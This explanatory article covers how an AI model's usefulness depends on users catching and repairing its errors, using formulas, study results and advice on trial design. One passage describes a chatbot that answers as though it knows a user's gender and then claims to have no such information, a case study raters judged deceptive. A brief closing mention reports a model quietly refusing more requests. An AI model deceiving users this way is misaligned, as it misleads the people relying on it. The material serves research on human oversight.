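# Measuring AI usefulness that depends on users catching and correcting its mistakes

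## Why a model's accuracy does not tell you how useful it is

The accuracy of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is the share of questions or tasks that it gets right. Developers usually publish it as a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers that the model works through alone. Usefulness instead depends on the work that people finish with the model's help. Because a person decides what to ask and what to do with the answer, a careful user can get good work out of a model that is often wrong. Using a model carelessly can leave someone worse off, even if it is nearly always right.

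### One brief, two readers

Suppose that an office asks a language model for a two-page brief on the labour market. The draft contains 20 figures, two of which are wrong. An unemployment rate is from the previous year, and a wage increase has its decimal point in the wrong place. Two colleagues, Ruth and Tom, each have to send a version of the draft to a client. Ruth checks the figures against the official tables and corrects both mistakes. Tom reads the draft for style and sends it on.

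If each figure counts as one task, the model got 18 of 20 right. Its *model-alone accuracy*, the share of tasks it gets right with no person involved, is therefore *a* = 0.90. If the whole brief counts as one task, the model scored zero out of one, so a published accuracy figure depends on what counts as a task. Ruth's noticing the mistakes is *error detection*. Everything she does about them afterwards is *repair*, whether she types in the right number, asks the model again or rewrites the paragraph herself. Tom's version goes out with two *escaped errors*, meaning errors still present in the work when someone hands it over or acts on it. *Assisted performance* is how good the final result is when a person works with the model. Here it is 100% for Ruth and 90% for Tom.

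A user who notices a mistake may still fail to correct it. Ruth might see that the wage figure looks odd and replace it with another wrong one. She might also distrust a correct figure and change it to a wrong one.

Whether the model helped either of them depends on how well similar people do without it. Say that they get 19 of 20 figures right, or 95%. *Uplift* is assisted performance compared with that baseline. Working as Ruth did brings an uplift of 5 percentage points, and working as Tom did brings a loss of 5 points, from the same model and the same draft. (Ruth also spent time on the tables, which counts against her gain.)

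The word "uplift" has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts a RAND paper, which applies it to any increase in human performance from access to AI, with the UK AI Safety Institute, which uses it for the help AI might give bad actors with harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, with no people involved. The broad sense fits Ruth and Tom. Strictly, uplift implies improvement and "treatment effect" is the neutral term, but "negative uplift" is a convenient name for harm. Measuring uplift takes an experiment in which researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model, and a benchmark has no such comparison group.

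### How users add value and how they lose it

A court-review trial is a good example of users improving on a model. In a default judgment, a court rules for the plaintiff because the defendant never responded, so court staff may be the only people who check the claim. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) asked 66 law students to review debt-collection cases from Los Angeles against seven legal requirements. Half the reviews came from students working alone, and half from students who saw an AI assistant's recommendation on each requirement, with the supporting passages from the case file.

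Unaided students were right 85% of the time about whether the creditor had documented the debtor's address, compared with 89% for the assistant alone and 92% for students with the assistant. Students with the assistant beat the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, by one to three points. Those margins are not statistically significant, but the students' gain over unaided students is. Students with the assistant caught most of its mistakes, but they also accepted some in cases that unaided students had judged correctly. Accepting a wrong output that the user could have rejected is called *over-reliance*.

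Two models can differ much more in their benchmark scores than in how well people do when using them. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested two models alone on 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, then had online workers answer the same questions by chatting with one or the other model. Alone, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. With users, the gap shrank to 9 points, or to 5 when users had first tried the question themselves.

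GPT-4o answered some questions correctly in all 50 of its solo trials, yet more than 300 conversations with users about those questions ended in a wrong answer. In 64% of these conversations, the model never gave the right answer, mostly because it gave no clear answer at all. Users had often asked a related but different question, for instance by leaving out information that a mathematics problem needed. In the other 36%, the model gave the right answer but the user submitted a different one. These percentages are approximate because a language model sorted the conversations. At least in this setting, badly asked questions led to more wrong answers than users ignoring correct answers did, and testing the model alone measures neither problem.

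Experts can also get little benefit from an accurate model. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of hundreds of professional radiologists by the economist Alex Moehring and collaborators. The AI tool alone outperformed about three-quarters of them, but radiologists with access to it did about as well, on average, as those without it. Those with access adjusted their judgments too little towards the tool's predictions. They also counted some evidence twice, because they overlooked that the tool often used the same information they had already used.

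Studies of AI assistance have found mixed results. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) lists earlier studies that found large gains, no gain and harm. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that users can benefit even when the AI alone does not have the right answer.

Tom's habit is common in offices. Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*, report that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. They mention the consultancy Deloitte Australia, which apologised after a A$440,000 report for the federal government turned out to contain several AI-generated errors. The 66% includes anyone who has done this even once, so it does not measure the share of outputs that go unchecked.

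### Rare errors in the strongest models

The court assistant ran on GPT-4.1, and *ChatBench* tested even older models. Evidence from late 2026 suggests that a model's accuracy still does not tell you how useful it is, though this may change as models approach perfect scores.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change names, order or layout but not the task. Each model answered every question six times.

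The ordinary score is the share of single tries that are right. The strict score is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right on four tries each, 16 right answers in all. For a question with *c* right answers in six tries, the chance that four tries drawn from the six are all right is C(*c*,4)/C(6,4), where C(*n*,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. This chance is 1 when *c* is 6, one third when *c* is 5, and one fifteenth when *c* is 4. The strict score for the family is the product of the chances for its four questions. A model that gives 23 right answers out of 24 on a family therefore scores 96% on the ordinary measure and 33% on the strict one.

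| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on one try and averaged 86% on the strict measure, which requires 16 successes. Some drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time would get all 16 tries right only 61% of the time if its errors were purely random. The actual average is higher because failures cluster on particular questions. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right in six tries, where asking again would not have helped.

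It matters most to users that a model's mistakes are hard to predict. Each family of questions contains four versions of nearly the same problem. For each of the 12 best models, in 61% to 85% of the families where the model made any mistake, it failed only one version and answered the other three correctly every time. A user who has seen a model answer three versions correctly has therefore learned little about how it will do on the fourth. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. That version got 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three got 11 combined, so checking with a second model would often not have helped either.

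A user's own sense of difficulty is also a poor guide to where a model will make mistakes. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved. The models were among their least accurate on counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy. This helps users in part, because the errors tend to be ones a person can see by checking, and raters typically needed about a minute per question. But busy readers tend not to check something as simple as a count. Redoing the task is also an imperfect check, since individual raters working without tools got 91% of the original questions right, fewer than the best models did.

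Wrong answers also tend to look like right ones. In 40% of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element, although a second AI judge put the share at 32%. Expressions of doubt or alternatives appeared in 39% of failures by Anthropic's models, 14% by Google's and 7% by OpenAI's. Nobody labelled the correct answers in the same way, so it is unclear whether hedging is more common in wrong answers, and it may not be a useful warning.

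These error rates do not apply to everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model from an earlier set had failed, so a model that gets 3% of this exam wrong may fail on a far smaller share of ordinary requests. The scattered pattern of the errors seems more likely to hold in everyday use than their frequency.

Small error rates add up in longer work. If a model gets each figure right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, only 54% of briefs with 20 figures will have every figure right. The other 46% need a user to catch and correct the mistakes, and nothing on the page shows which briefs those are.

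People also check less carefully when mistakes are rare. Ruth finds a mistake in one of every ten figures she looks up at 90% accuracy, but in only one of every fifty at 98%. The Wharton page quotes the operations researcher Gérard Cachon as saying that workers realize careful review will probably turn up nothing, so they put in less effort and it costs the firm more to motivate them. Karen Feigh, who studies how people work with automated decision aids, makes a related comparison with airport screeners in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), an essay that the Kansas Press Association republished. Screeners miss unusual threats more often than common ones, because it is easy to conclude that a rare threat is absent.

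A more accurate model therefore doesn't always improve the final work. If a model is 90% accurate and Ruth catches four in five of its errors, the client receives 2 wrong figures in 100. If she stops checking once the model reaches 98%, she saves time, but the client still receives 2 wrong figures in 100.

### Responsibility without authority

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, encountered this problem long before language models. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), David Woods analysed a hypothetical computer consultant of the kind engineers were then building. The user feeds it data, it returns a solution that is "usually" correct, and the user accepts or overrides that solution. Woods observed that this design leaves the user to gather data for the machine and filter out its bad answers, with little help in doing the filtering.

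Woods called the result a responsibility/authority double bind. The person remains responsible for the outcome and may overrule the machine in principle, but the machine's answer carries the authority in practice because a user who wrongly overrules it may face severe consequences. Woods expected people to escape the bind by either rejecting the machine's output every time or leaving the decision to it. People who refer a problem to a human specialist avoid this bind because they generally hand over the authority and the responsibility together. He warned that the person and the machine together might do worse than the machine alone.

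Users of today's chatbots can question an answer, supply missing facts or ask for another draft, whereas Woods's user could only accept or reject. But the user is still responsible for the result. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports on a Delaware case in which a brief cited legal authorities that an AI system had invented. The magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules and issued $3,000 sanctions against two of them. The third, the local counsel, had received the filing at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors.

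Woods also asked how well people can tell correct machine solutions from incorrect ones, and how much expertise that takes. He wrote that very little was known about it. Now that AI systems are in general use, his question has become how much of their usefulness depends on users detecting errors, and what happens when users cannot. Members of the public who ask a chatbot medical questions may be unable to detect its errors, and an Oxford trial set out to test that situation.

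## Separating the model's contribution from the user's

Separating the model's contribution from its users' helps in interpreting the results of that trial or any other. The first step is to sort tasks into those the model gets right on its own and those it gets wrong. Users can improve on the model's wrong answers, but they can only match its right answers or replace them with wrong ones.

### Gain, damage and the oracle ceiling

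*Accuracy when the model is wrong*, written *q0*, is the share of final answers that are right on tasks the model gets wrong alone. *Accuracy when the model is right*, written *q1*, is the same share on tasks the model gets right alone. With *a* as model-alone accuracy,

assisted accuracy = *a* × *q1* + (1 − *a*) × *q0*

Subtracting *a* from both sides gives the difference that the user makes:

assisted accuracy − *a* = (1 − *a*) × *q0* − *a* × (1 − *q1*)

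The user's gain is (1 − *a*) × *q0*, the share of all tasks where the model was wrong and the final answer is right. The user's damage is *a* × (1 − *q1*), the share where the model was right and the final answer is wrong.

In the labour-market brief, *a* is 0.90. Ruth fixed both wrong figures and left the other 18 alone, so her *q0* and *q1* are both 1 and her gain is 10 points. Tom's *q0* is 0 and he gained nothing. If Ruth had also changed one of the 18 correct figures to a wrong one, the damage would have been 5 points and she would have finished at 95%, no better than people who work without the model.

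A user who spoils some of a model's right answers has to correct a larger share of its errors to break even when the model is more accurate. At 90% accuracy, a user who spoils 1% of the right answers has to correct 9% of the errors to match the model. At 98% accuracy, the same user has to correct 49% of the errors. Here, a user who spoils more than about 2% of the right answers will be less accurate than the model alone, even after fixing every error.

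The gain also depends on what counts as the model working alone. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) design tests for job candidates who may use AI. Their baseline is the "AI floor", the pass rate of the best strategy that takes almost no effort and none of the skill being tested, such as submitting the model's reply unchanged or pasting the task in piece by piece. By the same logic, if asking twice is enough to get the right answer, a user who does so has contributed less than the formula suggests. A high floor also makes the user's contribution harder to measure. By their calculation, a test whose items have a 50% floor needs three times as many items as a test with no floor.

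The *oracle ceiling* is the accuracy that would result if the right answer were chosen whenever either the person or the model had it. It equals *a* + (1 − *a*) × *q0*, because it includes every correction of a wrong model answer and no changes from a right answer to a wrong one. To see what two independent sources could achieve, researchers measure *q0* in people who worked without the model.

### Raters who moved towards the model

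*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured these quantities on tasks that resemble overseeing AI systems. Raters judged, for example, whether a chatbot's last message was deceptive, or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. The 3,957 items came from eight datasets. Three people rated each item unassisted, three with one kind of AI help and three with another, for a total of 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online raters. The most common answer in each group of three counted as the human answer.

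Claude Sonnet 4.6, working alone, got *a* = 65.3% of the items right. This is low partly because Shi and colleagues kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%. The formula also applies to the unassisted raters, who never saw Sonnet's answers, because it only sorts final answers by whether the model was right. These raters were right on 36.7% of the items Sonnet got wrong, which contributes 0.347 × 0.367, or 12.7 points, and on about 76.3% of the items Sonnet got right, which contributes 0.653 × 0.763, or 49.8 points. Their total is 62.5%. The oracle ceiling is 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%, well above both the raters' score and Sonnet's.

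One kind of help, Top-N, showed raters up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, with a short reason for each. Raters could not see how confident Sonnet was. With these lists, *q0* fell to 20.6% and *q1* rose to about 83.6%. The two contributions became 7.1 and 54.6 points, totaling 61.7%.

The other kind, iterative subtask delegation, used Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini split each task into smaller questions, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Gemini alone was right on about 63.4% of the items.

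| Raters and comparison model | *q0* | *q1* | Gain (points) | Damage (points) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted, against Sonnet | 36.7% | 76.3% | 12.7 | 15.5 | 62.5% |
| Top-N lists, against Sonnet | 20.6% | 83.6% | 7.1 | 10.7 | 61.7% |
| Unassisted, against Gemini | 36.2% | 77.6% | 13.2 | 14.2 | 62.5% |
| Subtasks, against Gemini | 21.8% | 89.1% | 8.0 | 6.9 | 64.5% |

(Some entries follow by arithmetic from the published figures, so rows may be off by a tenth of a point.)

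With the lists, raters corrected far fewer of Sonnet's errors but also spoiled fewer of its right answers, and the two changes nearly cancelled out in the totals. The lists also lowered the oracle ceiling from 78.0% to about 72.4%, since people who repeat the model's mistakes have less to add to it. This matters most where people are there to stop something harmful. On unsafe detailed robot plans, accuracy fell from 89.7% unassisted to 81.2% with lists and 84.9% with subtasks, although it rose on safe plans.

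In one conversation, a user asked which statement about eating disorders fitted their demographic. The chatbot chose "statistically less likely", which assumes the user is male, and then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three unassisted raters correctly called this deceptive. Sonnet's list included that answer, but two of the three raters who saw the list chose the other one. Across the deception dataset, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and another answer on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time.

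Raters often had little to do on the subtasks except review them. On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks.

Choosing well between the two sources is difficult even for software. Shi and colleagues tested automatic rules that pick the human's or the model's answer, mostly according to how confident each one is. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help, the best rule for each combination still averaged 0.3 points below the better single source. The 78.0% is therefore an upper limit on what choosing could achieve, and nobody yet knows how to get close to it.

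### How far to trust the pattern

Shi and colleagues describe their comparison between kinds of help as observational. They ran the conditions as separate studies, and their records do not show that participants were assigned at random, so the groups may have differed in skill. On the robot items, 11 people made all the unassisted judgements and 43 made those with subtasks. They also tested each kind of help with only one model, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the model.

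The three-person votes overstate how accurate individual raters are. On the cultural questions, unassisted raters averaged 60% individually and 71% as committees. Larger panels are more accurate still. On one dataset, leftover data had given the unassisted condition about seven answers per question, compared with three for the assisted conditions, which reversed the apparent effect of assistance until the researchers removed the leftover data. The main pattern still holds for individuals. Averaged equally over the eight datasets, the lists lowered individual accuracy by 12.6 points where Sonnet was wrong and raised it by 10.7 points where Sonnet was right.

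A more serious problem is that *q0* and *q1* here depend on the model's standalone answers, not on the advice that raters saw. On one dataset of fact-finding questions, the standalone Sonnet could search the web, but the Sonnet that wrote the lists could not. Accuracy with the lists fell by 26.3 points on that dataset. The calculation may count a rater who trusted a wrong suggestion as having spoiled a right answer that the model never gave them.

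Better-controlled evidence supports the same conclusion. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* reanalyses an experiment that Gagan Bansal and others published in 2021, in which 1,621 people were randomly assigned to work alone or with an AI's advice. Everyone with advice saw the same advice on each item, so we know what the AI told them. The tasks were judging whether book and beer reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from a law-school admission test.

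| Task | Change where the AI was right | Change where the AI was wrong | Share of the available gain realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | +6.3 points | −10.9 points | 38% |
| Beer reviews | +11.3 points | −13.2 points | 36% |
| Logic questions | +24.7 points | −14.2 points | 21% |

The changes are relative to people working alone. The last column shows how much people with advice closed the gap between the better of the two sources and the oracle ceiling. On each of the 23 items the AI got wrong, people with advice did worse than people without it.

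Help does not always lower accuracy where the model is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested an earlier form of the lists, with two candidate answers, on 122 items where the model had low confidence. The lists raised accuracy by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the second increase was not statistically significant.

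The oracle ceiling can also be too low because it is based on picking one of two existing answers. A person and a model working together might find an answer that neither had, and *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* notes that such a team could exceed the ceiling.

### Why *q0* is not a catch rate

Shi's unassisted raters scored 36.7% without seeing any of Sonnet's answers. They knew, or worked out, some answers that Sonnet did not. *q0* is therefore not the share of the model's errors that users catch.

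If researchers record what a user thinks before seeing the model's answer, they can separate the cases. On tasks where the model is wrong, there are four possibilities:

| User's first answer | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The user kept a right answer |
| Right | Wrong | The user gave up a right answer (over-reliance) |
| Wrong | Right | The user found an answer that neither had at first |
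| Wrong | Wrong | The error escaped |

*q0* combines the two rows that end in a right answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that researchers cannot infer reliance when the first answer and the advice agree. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) compares definitions and shows that common measures also leave out every case in which both the first answer and the advice were wrong. These measures therefore miss the third row, which includes some of the most useful repairs.

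First answers show how much of *q0* is prior knowledge. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets with about 41,800 human choices, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When a person was right and the AI disagreed, the person kept the right answer in 80% of cases. When the AI was right and the person was wrong, the person switched in only 34%. (For some datasets, Berger and colleagues had to infer these rates by comparing separate groups.)

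Their model of advice-taking converts these rates into *q0* and *q1*. It covers yes-or-no tasks and assumes that the person's errors are unrelated to the AI's. If *h* is the person's accuracy alone, then *q0* is *h* times the rate of keeping right answers, and *q1* is *h* plus (1 − *h*) times the rate of switching to right advice. Someone who is right 70% of the time alone would have a *q0* of 0.70 × 0.80 = 56% and a *q1* of 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.34 = 80%. The 56% consists entirely of tasks this person had already answered correctly before seeing the AI's wrong advice. Without any advice, they would have been right on 70% of the tasks the AI gets wrong.

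The 80% also means little on its own, since a person who ignores all advice keeps every right answer. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* therefore adds the two rates. The sum is 1 for anyone who keeps or switches answers without regard to who is right, no matter how often they switch. Berger and colleagues' rates add up to 1.14, so people did only slightly better than that. In the *ChatBench* conversations, the sum was 1.47 among users who had first answered alone. That figure is based on whether the model usually gets the question right, which may differ from whether it gave a particular user the right answer.

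Peh and colleagues measure people's skill at checking a text by combining two rates. The hit rate *H* is the share of errors that checkers correct, and the false-alarm rate *FA* is the share of true statements they wrongly change. The skill score is *d′* = Φ⁻¹(*H*) − Φ⁻¹(*FA*), where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. If two checkers each correct 60% of the errors, but one wrongly changes 1% of the true statements and the other changes 20%, their scores are 2.58 and 1.09.

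*q0* also mixes detection with repair. For a user who starts from the model's answer, *q0* is the share of errors the user notices multiplied by the share of those they correct. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes two hypothetical people, Avery and Blake, who use an AI to sort images into 1,000 classes. Both always recognize when the AI is wrong and then classify the image themselves. Avery reaches 82% accuracy and Blake 55%, only because Avery is better at the task.

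Measuring a true catch rate therefore requires recording, from the session itself, both the wrong answer the model gave and what the user did with it. Without both records, the result can be misleading, as with one of Shi's fact-finding questions, about a Danish film director. Gemini reached the right name, but the subtask method showed raters only its smaller questions and some of the answers. Each of the three raters ended up with a different wrong director. In the formula, this looks like users changing a right answer to a wrong one, but the raters never saw the right answer.

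### From accuracy to value

Accuracy weights every task equally and leaves out the effort of checking. A worked example shows what changes when the measure includes that effort and the harm errors cause. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from a study.

Suppose a model is right on 90% of tasks. A right result adds 10 to the total value, and an error the user misses subtracts 50. Checking subtracts 0.5 per task, and each repair subtracts 3. For simplicity, assume the user correctly repairs every error they catch and never spoils a right answer.

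A user who accepts everything gets 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4.0 per task. A user who checks and catches 60% of the errors ends up with 96% correct results and 4% wrong ones. After subtracting 0.5 for checking and 0.18 for repairs, this user gets 9.6 − 2.0 − 0.5 − 0.18 = 6.92. The increase of 2.92, or 42% of the total, depends on the user catching errors. A user who does the same checks but catches only 10% of the errors gets 4.07, only 0.07 more than the user who accepts everything.

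| | Escaped error costs 50 | Escaped error costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 4.00 | −1.00 |
| Check and catch 10% of errors | 4.07 | −0.43 |
| Check and catch 60% of errors | 6.92 | 4.92 |

If each uncaught error loses 100, accepting every output loses 1 per task. The model is just as accurate as before, but it now has value only if the user catches more than about 14% of its errors.

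If a right answer is worth 10 and an error subtracts 50, each right answer that the user changes to a wrong one loses 60. Changing about 5% of the right answers this way would cancel the whole benefit of 2.92.

Measuring the model's uplift also requires a comparison with someone who works without it. Suppose that doing the task by hand takes 3 units of effort and gives the right result 95% of the time. With a loss of 50 per error, that is worth 9.5 − 2.5 − 3 = 4.0, the same as a user gets by accepting all of the model's output. The model therefore adds no value for users who never check, and adds 2.92 for those who catch 60% of its errors.

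Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, worked out the general rule for choosing between accepting an answer and doing the task by hand. Let a right result be worth 1, and on the same scale let β be the penalty for a mistake and λ the effort of doing the task. Let *h* be the person's own accuracy. Accepting is at least as good as doing the task by hand when the answer's chance of being right is at least *h* − λ/(1 + β). In the example, this threshold is 0.95 − 0.3/6 = 0.90, which is why the two options tie.

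Under the rule, when the model flags a mistaken answer as doubtful, the user only has to redo the task, but when the model is confident, the user accepts the mistake. Bansal and colleagues therefore trained models to maximise the value of the final decisions instead of accuracy, and tested them with simulated users. On a dataset built to illustrate the idea, a simple model trained this way lost 16.5 points of accuracy but produced more value. On hospital records, the same approach raised the measure of value used in training but lowered the value of the decisions actually made, so giving up accuracy did not reliably lead to better decisions.

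The example also treats the effort of checking as fixed, but in practice it depends on how thoroughly someone checks. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models the same choice mathematically, and in its model obvious errors are easy to find, while deeper ones take recalculation or an expert. Catching 90% of errors would then take more than the 0.5 needed to catch 60%.

Checking stops being worthwhile once errors are rare enough. In the example where each error counts as a loss of 50, a check that catches 60% of errors is no longer worth doing once the model is wrong on fewer than about 1.5% of tasks. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which measures the loss from errors in minutes, derives a similar threshold for workers who adjust their checking to the error rate. Above the threshold, a better model saves these workers time but leaves the same share of defects in their finished work,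 as with Ruth at 98% accuracy.

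## Designing a trial that can tell repair from acceptance

Trials of AI systems usually compare people who have the system with people who do not. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran such a trial with 500 people on four general work tasks, such as planning work and explaining what information means. AISI's *AI and the future of work* reports that people with a language model scored 25% more points on average than people without one, with no significant difference in time taken. This is evidence of uplift, but it does not show how much of the gain came from the model's answers and how much from people correcting them.

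Suppose people get 60% of tasks right by themselves and 75% with a model, an uplift of 15 points. If the model alone would get 65%, users improved on it by 10 points. If it would get 75%, they may have accepted every answer. If it would get 90%, they scored 15 points lower than if they had copied its answers. An ordinary trial can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't test the model alone. AISI plans to fill this gap by testing AI systems on its tasks with minimal human input.

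### Four comparison groups

A fuller trial compares four conditions on the same tasks: people alone, the model alone, people who see one fixed answer from the model, and people who converse with it freely.

| Groups compared | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| People conversing and people alone | Uplift |
| People conversing and the model alone | The users' gain minus their damage, including the effect of how they ask |
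| People with a fixed answer and people alone | How seeing the answer changes people's accuracy |
| People with a fixed answer and that answer alone | How well people judge and correct an answer |
| People conversing and people with a fixed answer | What people gain or lose by asking their own questions |

A fixed answer gives the cleanest test of error detection, because every participant sees the same output and the researchers know what is wrong with it. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) draws on seven clinical studies of this kind, in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's advice and then made a final decision. In one, 21 medical professionals from the University Hospital of Siena classified 20 heart tracings with help from a simulated AI. Simulating the AI lets researchers choose which answers are wrong.

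But a fixed answer prevents users from doing much of what they normally do to repair an error, such as asking again or supplying a missing fact. Free conversation lets them do this, but it also makes them write the question themselves, which caused many of the wrong answers in *ChatBench*. A fifth group could separate the two effects by starting with the fixed answer and then discussing it with the AI.

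Testing the model alone also needs some care, because the test format affects the score. Chang and colleagues first tested their models in the standard way, allowing them to reply only with the letter of a multiple-choice option. Those scores differed from the accuracy of people using the models by 21 percentage points on average. When the models could reply freely, as they did to users, the difference fell to 10 points. Researchers who take the model-alone score from a published benchmark may therefore mistake an effect of the test format for repair or damage by users.

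Asking people for a first answer helps measure over-reliance, but it may change how they then use the model. Chang and colleagues therefore randomly assigned some people to answer first and others to go straight to the chatbot.

### Why the model's quality should vary

A trial can also tell repair from acceptance by giving some people a weak model and others a strong one. If *q0* and *q1* are the same for both models, then by the formula for assisted accuracy, each extra point of model-alone accuracy adds *q1* − *q0* points to the final result. This gain is a full point for users who accept everything and zero for users who fix every error and spoil nothing, since their work is perfect with either model. It is also zero for users who ignore the model, but they are only as accurate as people working alone, so the trial still needs a group working without the model for comparison.

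In *ChatBench*, users gained only 0.36 points for each point of difference between the models. Repair explains only part of this. Users sometimes recognised mistakes in the weaker model's reasoning, but their unclear questions also held back the stronger model.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* reports more direct evidence against pure acceptance. People improved on average even with a model that scored below the typical person working alone. If they had copied all its answers, their scores would have fallen.

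In practice, *q0* and *q1* probably change with the model, since a stronger model's remaining errors may be harder to spot. Researchers therefore also need to compare good and bad outputs from the same model.

Joint Activity Testing does this. Researchers at Ohio State University have developed the method since 2020, among them David Woods, who described the responsibility/authority double bind in 1985. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes their largest study, in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases. They worked with no AI help, with an AI prediction of the patient's chance of needing emergency care, with AI notes highlighting relevant data, or with both.

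In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), participants rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10, and did well if they rated emergencies high and other cases low. When the AI's predictions were most correct, participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse. A loss of 100% implies that participants no longer told emergencies from other cases, and a larger loss implies that they gave emergencies lower ratings than other cases. Adding notes to the predictions made little difference.

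The algorithm performed poorly on some cases that the nurses found easy on their own, but the nurses got those cases wrong too once they saw its misleading predictions. Testing the nurses and the AI separately would have wrongly suggested that the nurses would catch the AI's mistakes.

Averages can hide this kind of failure. As a rough illustration, if good predictions improve performance by 60%, misleading ones worsen it by 108%, and one prediction in ten is misleading, performance still improves by 43% on average. Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) lists two minimum requirements that the researchers draw from the study: testing people and AI together, and testing them across the full range from strong to weak AI performance.

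The study is a limited measure of correction. Most participants were undergraduates, and none could question the AI or ask it to try again. The figures also describe the AI's best and worst predictions, so calculating its net benefit would require a separate estimate of how often each kind occurs.

### Planted and natural errors

Misleading outputs can be the model's own mistakes or errors that experimenters plant. Planting is more efficient, because if a model is right 98% of the time, researchers need about 10,000 of its outputs to show people 200 wrong ones. It also lets them control how serious each error is and where it appears, and they know exactly what there was to catch.

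However, planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than the ones a model makes. Many of the failures in *Humanity's First Exam* were near misses, and an experimenter inventing mistakes might choose more obvious ones. Planting errors is also awkward in free conversation, because the model may correct the mistake as soon as the user asks about it.

As a reasonable compromise, researchers can run the model many times in advance, save its real mistakes, and show participants more of them than they would normally see. They can then weight the results by the model's true accuracy. This still overstates how often users correct mistakes if people check more carefully when they keep finding errors, as the research on rare errors suggests they do. Researchers could estimate the size of this effect by running the trial at two error rates.

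### Stakes, audits and records

How carefully people check depends on what they lose by missing an error. Chang and colleagues paid $5.00 for finishing the study and $0.10 for each correct answer, so a participant who missed an error lost ten cents. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI's chemical and biological risks, warns that incentives may have a dramatic effect on performance. Paying people by the task rewards them for skipping the check. Deducting money for each missed error, in proportion to the harm it would do at work, would be more realistic.

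The choice of participants also matters. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 researchers who had experience of running uplift studies. One had used law students to study AI in legal work because practising lawyers were too expensive. This substitution is a particular problem when a trial measures who can spot errors, since lawyers may catch mistakes that students miss.

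To count escaped errors, someone has to audit the finished work in every group. People working alone make mistakes too, and auditing only the AI-assisted work would miss those mistakes and make unassisted work look better than it is. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that graders apply the same criteria to every group without knowing which group produced the work. It suggests removing identifying details, shuffling the order and setting a minimum level of agreement between graders. Otherwise, a grader may be impressed by fluent writing or look harder for mistakes in work they know involved AI.

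AISI used AI graders and compared a sample of their scores with human graders' scores. Agreement ranged from 0.69 to 0.92 across the four tasks, on a scale where 1 is perfect. This may be good enough for measuring overall quality, but AI graders are riskier for counting escaped errors, because different models often fail on the same questions and the grader could miss the AI assistant's mistakes.

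Unlike graders, participants nearly always know whether they have AI. As Paskov and colleagues point out, the results may therefore partly reflect what people expect AI to do for them.

Researchers also need to record what the model told each user, what the user edited, and when each step happened. They should use the same version of the model throughout the trial. One interviewee noticed that a model had begun refusing more requests even though its name hadn't changed. If that happened during a three-month trial, early and late participants might be using different systems.

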